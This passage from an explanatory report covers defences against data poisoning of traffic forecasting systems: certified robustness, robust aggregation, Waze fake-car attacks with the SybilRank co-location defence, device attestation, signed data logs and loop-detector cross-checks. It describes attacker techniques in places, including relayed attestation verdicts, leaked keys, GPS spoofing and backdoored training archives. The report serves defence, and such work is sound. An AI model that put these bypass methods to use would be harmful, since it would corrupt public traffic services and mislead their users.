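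Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on house prices, diamond prices, temperatures, life expectancy and spam. On the smaller of two house-price datasets, their best vote-based method certified that half the predictions would stay within 15% of the true price if an attacker corrupted 1% of the training data, or about 26 records, but this variant certifies only against deletions. A simpler method, which takes the median outcome of the most similar past records, covered both additions and deletions and certified 30% of the predictions against 4% corruption.

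Another approach tracks how far poisoning could shift a model during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates, at each step, the lowest and highest value that every parameter could take under any permitted poisoning. The researchers used it to calculate an upper limit on the error of a small neural network trained on household electricity data, and the limit remained informative even when the attacker could alter every record by a restricted amount. The ranges widen as training continues, so longer training or a higher learning rate weakens the guarantee. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids approximating these ranges by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem, but notes that certifying training against poison is still "comparatively under-explored".

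The electricity test seems to be the closest anyone has come to a certificate against poisoning for time-series forecasting. Apparently no one has published one for a traffic forecaster, or for any of the large neural networks that researchers have shown to be vulnerable to backdoors.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Most of these methods make forecasts somewhat worse when nobody is attacking. The table compares errors on clean data. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, and FLTrust weights each update by how closely it matches one the server computes from trusted data.

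| Method | Forecast | Usual error | Error with the method | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, influential sensors | Speeds, PEMS-BAY (MAE) | 2.03 | 2.09 | 3% |
| Adversarial training, standard | Speeds, PEMS-BAY (MAE) | 2.03 | 2.12 | 4% |
| Adversarial training, disturbed data only | Calls, Milan (squared error) | 0.0173 | 0.0509 | 194% |
| Median or trimmed mean | Internet use, Milan (MAE) | 0.211 | 0.211 | None |
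| Krum | Internet use, Milan (MAE) | 0.211 | 0.221 | 5% |
| FLTrust | Internet use, Milan (MAE) | 0.211 | 0.242 | 15% |

The third row comes from Ilbert and colleagues. Its increase looks larger because it is measured in squared error. In the original units it is about 71%, which is still far more than on PEMS-BAY. Their model trained only on disturbed sequences and had just three past readings as input, any of which the attacker could change by up to 30% of the full range. On PEMS-BAY, the attacker left 90% of the sensors unaltered, so the model could rely on their readings.

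Using the median does not appear to reduce forecast accuracy in Milan, but that result is an average over 100 stations, and forecasts could still be much worse at a few unusual ones, like the ski resort.

Certificates reduce accuracy more, because each model in the vote is trained on only a fraction of the data. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, splitting the data into the largest number of parts lowered the share of accurate predictions by up to 28%. The loss would probably be larger for traffic models. If a trainer split one year into nine blocks, each model would learn from about six weeks, and only one or two of the models would have any snow in their training data.

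## Can the origin of the data be checked?

A provenance check tests where a record came from, whereas outlier filters and robust training assess its value. Suppose traffic on a road usually moves at 50 km/h. An emulated phone reports 42 km/h, which most filters would keep. After a crash, a working road sensor reports 20 km/h, which most filters would delete. An operator who can check the sources can reject the phone's report because no car was there and keep the sensor's report because the sensor was working.

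### Phones that vouch for each other

After filling Waze with virtual cars, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Ghost Riders* that real phones use their own Wi-Fi to confirm each other's presence. They chose Wi-Fi because software can fake satellite positions, and retrofitting mobile phone masts to confirm where phones are would be impractical on a large scale. The navigation company's server tells one phone to broadcast a Wi-Fi network under a random name that keeps changing. A second phone nearby reports the name it picks up, and the server stores a co-location record as proof that the two phones were once near each other.

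Wi-Fi has a convenient range for cars. The test always worked between two phones in parked cars within 80 metres of each other, and never at 160 metres. On a highway at about 65 mph, it worked 98% of the time within 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

Over time the records link real phones into a large network. Fake phones can link to each other freely, but to link them to real users the attacker has to carry a physical phone, called a gateway, past those users. The SybilRank algorithm uses this difference. It starts short random walks from a few trusted points, such as hotel Wi-Fi networks with known locations, and ranks each account by how often the walks end there, adjusted for its number of links. A walk that reaches a phone with 20 equally weighted links, one of them to the attacker's gateway, has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing over, so fake accounts tend to rank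 low.

Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 real users and measured the chance that SybilRank ranked a randomly chosen fake account below a randomly chosen real one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Fake accounts | Gateways | Links to real users | Chance of ranking a fake below a real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | up to 50,000 | above 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.99 |
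| 50 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 60,000 | about 0.75 |

The attacker needed at least 500 gateways to hide 1,000 fake accounts completely, which brought the value down to 0.5. This made the attack much more expensive, since it had previously needed only one modest server.

The defence is weaker against small groups, which matters because one fake vehicle was enough to make an empty road look jammed. Someone who needs only five fake cars could buy five phones and drive around with them. The published test also doesn't seem to prevent relaying, in which one gateway passes the network name it detects to many fake accounts, which then all report having been there. The simulations assume that every extra gateway is another physical phone, so they may overstate the attacker's costs. They also rely on a mathematical model of how often people meet, because the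 researchers found no suitable public data on real encounters.

Some honest users would look suspicious too. One test treated the lowest-ranked 10% of accounts as fake. With 10,000 real accounts and 1,000 fake ones, that is 1,100 accounts, so at least 100 of them must be real. Wang and colleagues suggest giving new or unlinked accounts less weight in the traffic estimate until they have met other users, rather than banning them.

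This approach may suit training data better than a live map, because an operator preparing an archive can wait a few weeks and then leave out accounts that never met another user. The honest data lost would come mostly from rural roads, where drivers meet few other users. The researchers recommended the method to Waze, but their paper doesn't report that Waze adopted it.

### Is there a real phone behind the report?

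Device attestation lets a phone prove to a server that it is genuine and runs an unmodified app. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a service that does this for Android. The service can detect emulators, which both groups of researchers used against Waze. The navigation company has to request the check and decide what to do with the result.

Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* distinguishes three levels of trust. The basic level shows that the check ran on a physical phone, though that phone could be acting for a virtual one. The middle level requires a locked bootloader and a certified operating system, and the highest also requires a security update from the past year. When Google added the update requirement in May 2025, it expected the number of phones reaching the highest level to fall by about 14.5%. A traffic service that accepted reports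 only from phones at the highest level would lose many honest reports, and forecasts could lose the most accuracy in districts where people keep their phones longer.

The app can also tie each check to the contents of a particular report, so that nobody can alter the position on its way to the server. But checking every report could exceed the default limit of 10,000 requests a day across all of an app's users. If 10,000 people each drove for half an hour and reported once a minute, the app would need 300,000. A developer can ask for a higher limit or check less often. Apple's equivalent, App Attest, avoids repeating the full check. As Apple explained in a 2026 session for developers, the phone creates a key in its secure hardware, has it attested, and then uses it to sign later messages. The server also checks a counter in these messages, which helps it spot copies.

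Attackers can get around attestation by obtaining valid results from real devices and passing them to bots, which Google warns is common. To counter this, Google tells developers how many checks a device has requested in the past hour. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes a similar count but says that it cannot detect fraud "with absolute certainty". Such counts would expose one phone used to attest 500 fake cars, but might miss 250 phones used for two each.

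Attackers can also use leaked attestation keys. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, written for a digital wallet, notes that people who modify their phones often use such keys to get past Google's check. The ministry plans a database of leaked keys, which would let a server reject them, but only after someone has discovered the leak.

### Signed messages and logs of changes

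An attacker who breaks into the communication link can change the safety messages that connected cars broadcast, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of attacks on transport systems. A digital signature exposes such changes. The car computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. If someone changes a speed from 50 km/h to 10 km/h in transit, the check fails. The receiver can also reject messages from a made-up car, because the sender has no approved key.

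The same technique can protect an archive. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners issued in May 2025, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for AI training data. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), developers should record how they obtained, processed and modified their data, and log changes in a signed ledger where entries can be added but not edited.

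In a common design, each entry contains a fingerprint of the data and a fingerprint of the previous entry. A fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if even one reading changes. Altering an old entry would therefore break the link to every later one.

Such a log would be most useful against insiders and intruders. The published backdoors typically overwrite about a third of an attacked channel's history. If an intruder did this directly in the database, the archive would no longer match its last logged fingerprint. If an employee did it through the normal editing system, the log would show who made the change and when. In either case, the trainer could restore the earlier version and retrain the model. The log would also help the trainer tell tampering from legitimate changes, such as Caltrans's reprocessing of its speed data, if whoever made the change recorded the reason.

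A log can't help if the data were false when they arrived, because it stores a fake phone's reports just as it stores real ones. It also has to start early, because it can't show what happened to the data before then. A transport agency that signs a file it bought from a vendor can prove that nobody has changed the file since signing it, but not that the vendor's probe vehicles existed.

### Comparing phones with loops in the road

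Signatures and attestation cannot show that a report is true. For that, an operator needs an independent measurement. In *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation* (2024), Wang, Wang and Ban used measurements from wired loop detectors to defend the traffic-light queue estimate that their semi-derivative attack had distorted.

Phones record how long vehicles take to pass the junction, and loops record when each vehicle enters and leaves a spot on the road. These measurements can't be compared directly, so the defence turns each into an estimate of the queue's length. In a version that Wang describes in a 2023 thesis, it then calculates

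A_k = (queue from loops in cycle k) − (queue from phones in cycle k)

where a cycle is one full sequence of the traffic lights. An isolation forest scores the latest three differences together, because random errors are unlikely to produce several large gaps in a row. If the forest raises an alarm, the operator replaces the phones' estimate with the loops' estimate or combines the two.

Comparing the data with loop detector measurements can expose an attack that no outlier filter would detect. In the simplified queue attack, the altered delays moved the end of the queue from 40 to 45 seconds without leaving any residuals, but accurate loop detectors would still measure it at 40 seconds.

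To find the individual false records, the method fits lines to random groups of vehicles, as RANSAC does, but keeps the line whose queue length is closest to the estimate from the loops. It then tags vehicles that lie far from that line. This works only if enough clean records remain. In the example with five vehicles, every group gives 45 seconds, so the operator could correct the queue length but couldn't tell which vehicles' records were false.

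The table compares the 2023 and 2024 results. Recall is the share of attacks the method found, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Measure | 2023, simulation | 2024, simulation | 2024, real traffic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for attacked cycles | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Precision for attacked cycles | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Queue-length error before correction | 18% | 26% | 54% |
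| Queue-length error after correction | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Recall for poisoned vehicles | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Precision for poisoned vehicles | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The 2024 results are strong, but those from a year earlier were much weaker, which suggests that the method depends heavily on its set-up. The attacks in 2024 also distorted the queue more, which may have made them easier to detect. Results worsened when Wang raised the standard deviation of the random errors in the phones' travel times from 3 to 5. Recall for attacked cycles fell from 0.60 to 0.41, and the correction removed 9% of the queue-length error instead of 22%.

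Even the 2024 version missed about a quarter of the poisoned vehicles in the real data, because the attack changed each vehicle's data so little. These misses matter less for a training archive, because an engineer who knows that a cycle is suspect can leave out all of its phone data. Identifying the vehicles is more useful for catching the same attacker elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also compared the defence with loops against three robust fitting methods as the attack made more changes. RANSAC hardly reduced the error at any stage. Huber regression and TRIM did little against subtle poisoning, although the thesis reports that they helped considerably after about 50 rounds of changes, when the false records were easier to distinguish. The defence with loops kept the error within 8% throughout, and in the thesis the error rose only from 4.5% to 7% between 10 and 110 rounds. These errors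 are measured against the estimate that clean phone data would give, so they exclude the queue model's ordinary inaccuracy and may look smaller than the errors in the table.

The isolation forest is an ordinary detector, so the advantage comes from the extra data. An attacker who controls only the phones can make their reports agree with each other but not with the loops. The tests covered queues at single junctions, and Wang and colleagues planned to extend the method to traffic prediction along a whole road. Nobody seems to have tested it on the archive of a neural forecaster. An operator could apply the same idea by comparing the average phone speed with the loop speed for each interval and leaving out intervals where the two persistently disagree.

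### Watching a whole city from fixed sensors

Even without access to the phones' reports, a transport agency may see their effect on traffic. In *Online transportation network cyber-attack detection based on stationary sensor data* (2023), Sun, Luo and Chen simulated attackers in Chattanooga, Tennessee, who clear a route for themselves by filling it with slow virtual cars. Other drivers avoid the false jam, and fixed sensors record where they go.

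The researchers trained an autoencoder on the flow and speed at 50 sensors, using 70 days of simulated normal traffic. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar traffic patterns badly, so the detector raises an alarm for any five-minute interval whose reconstruction error is above the 99th percentile of errors on normal data. In one run with 360 normal and 360 attacked intervals, it missed 12 attacked intervals and raised 5 false alarms. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.96. After the researchers added bad weather and crashes, the score was 0.943, with false alarms in 1.5% of normal intervals.

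Half the test intervals contained attacks, which is far more than a real city would have. If attackers were active for one hour a month, there would be 12 attacked intervals and about 8,630 normal ones. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would then produce about 130 false alarms a month, or more than ten for every attacked interval. Somebody would need to investigate each alarm before deleting any data.

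The method also detects only attacks that divert enough traffic for the sensors to register. A false report at three in the morning might enter the archive without diverting anyone, so the sensors would show nothing unusual. The simulated attackers raised the displayed travel times on their routes by 30% to 300%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the conditions.

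### Where to put a few trusted sensors

An agency can't monitor every road, so it has to choose where to put its sensors. Sun and colleagues started with 10 sensors and used a search algorithm to choose sites for 10 more, balancing better detection against more useful information about ordinary traffic. They tested the resulting placement on four simpler detectors.

| Detector | Score with 10 sensors | Score with 20 sensors |
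|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.781 | 0.964 |
| One-class SVM | 0.829 | 0.961 |
| Elliptic envelope | 0.713 | 0.901 |
| Isolation forest | 0.548 | 0.736 |

The local outlier factor, which compares each record with its nearest neighbours, had an advantage because the search used it. In a separate test with 25 randomly placed sensors, it scored only 0.767 at recognising attacks, whereas the one-class SVM scored 0.951. Good placement therefore seems to matter much more for the local outlier factor than for the one-class SVM, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different set-ups.

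Yu and colleagues place sensors where an attack would change the planner's decision. They divided their model of Anaheim into 27 postal areas and simulated a different attack on each. The planner chose among eight routes between two pairs of origins and destinations. Attacks in 20 of the areas made little or no difference to the best choice, so a sensor there would have been of little use. Monitoring five well-chosen areas brought the total travel cost close to the best possible level, while monitoring five random areas sometimes left it much higher.

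This saving in sensors depends on the planner's narrow task. A forecaster that serves a whole city has users on nearly every road, so it would need more sensors. The method also requires a list of possible attacks in advance and assumes that attacks on different roads are independent. The attacks were also crude, with a reported average false increase of 30 times a road's capacity. Unless that figure is a misprint, a check for impossible values would catch them without any sensors.

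### Genuine phones can send false reports

The 99 phones in the Berlin handcart would probably have passed attestation. They might also have collected co-location records with the phones of people walking past. But those records would also have shown that the 99 phones stayed beside each other, so the server could have counted them as one vehicle. The same rule would count a full bus as one vehicle, which works for forecasting speed but would undercount passengers when forecasting crowding. Loop detectors offer another check, because a handcart doesn't trigger them the way a long queue of cars does.

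Satellite spoofing defeats attestation even more easily, because an untampered phone calculates a false position from the fake signals and signs it. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction*, by Wang, Hong and Ban, proposes checking the position against roadside units, which are radio stations that communicate with passing vehicles. Between units, the vehicle's motion sensors estimate the distance and direction it has travelled. A large gap between that estimate and the satellite position suggests spoofing.

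In Wang's tests, this defence worked best when the roadside units were close together. When an attacker gradually moved the reported position away from the true one, recall was 0.83 with units 1 km apart and 0.65 with units 2 km apart. For a sudden, constant shift, recall was 0.99 at both spacings, but precision fell from 0.86 at 1 km to 0.72 at 2 km, so more of the alarms were false. Ordinary navigation apps don't communicate with roadside units, so this defence would mainly suit connected cars.

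A digital signature doesn't prove that the data is true, because the sender may be dishonest. A taxi company can sign trips that never happened, and the owner of a connected car may be able to feed it false readings before it signs them. Signatures still make it easier to hold the source responsible. If investigators later find that a company invented trips, whoever trains the model can find and remove everything that company supplied.

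### When the trusted sensor is wrong or missing

Wang and colleagues assume that loops are safe from cyberattacks because they send their data over wires. Wiring makes loops harder to reach, but they can still be attacked. *MDRC* (2026), a study of traffic-signal control, instead assumes that attackers can corrupt sensors, disrupt their communications or disable some of them. Once a separate system detects an attack, the study's method reconstructs usable traffic data without relying on data known to be clean. The method covers live inputs, not training data, but the study shows that some researchers no longer assume road sensors are secure.

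An intruder in a central database could alter the loop readings and the phone data together so that they still agreed. Signing the readings at the roadside would make this harder, because the intruder would also need the sensor's key. The comparison may also reject data from accurate phones if a loop breaks and reports free-flowing traffic during a jam. Sun and colleagues do not test such malfunctions.

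Many roads have no loop detectors. Empty rural roads, where a single fake car can set the recorded speed, probably have fewer than busy ones. Wang and colleagues suggest using models to estimate traffic between sensors, but estimates from distant sensors will miss some local jams. Road sensors can't be used to check the data behind demand forecasts, because they can't count people who want a taxi. An operator might compare trips with payments instead, but drivers who fake rides to earn a bonus may pay for those rides themselves.

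### Proof of identity can expose people's movements

Co-location records show which phones met, which could reveal who works or lives together. *Ghost Riders* reduces the privacy risk by using random network names, so bystanders can't use them to follow a phone. Phones also need to prove their presence only occasionally, because a successful check could remain valid for months. The company that keeps the records can still see which phones met.

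Long-term identifiers help detect fake accounts but also make people easier to track. Waze stopped showing permanent identifiers to other users but could still recognise accounts internally, so protecting users from each other doesn't have to prevent the company from detecting fakes. It is more difficult to protect users from tracking by the company itself and still detect fakes. Connected cars can change their signing keys regularly to make tracking harder, but a car with 20 valid keys at once might be able to pose as 20 cars.

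Phone makers offer a way to record abuse without storing a history of trips. Google lets a developer keep three yes-or-no values for each device, and Apple allows two. A navigation company could use one to mark a phone that had sent false traffic reports. Google's values survive if the owner resets the phone. An engineer can't use either company's values to see where a phone has been, or to work out which old records to delete.

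The queue defence gives a rough idea of how much privacy protection weakens detection. To protect drivers, it normally uses only the pattern of delays at one junction. When Wang and colleagues checked vehicles at two junctions, recall for the poisoned ones rose by about 30%, but this requires recognising the same vehicle in both places. Loops avoid the problem because they register cars without identifying them. An operator can use them to reject a suspicious interval without knowing whose phone sent the false reports, but doing so also discards the honest reports.
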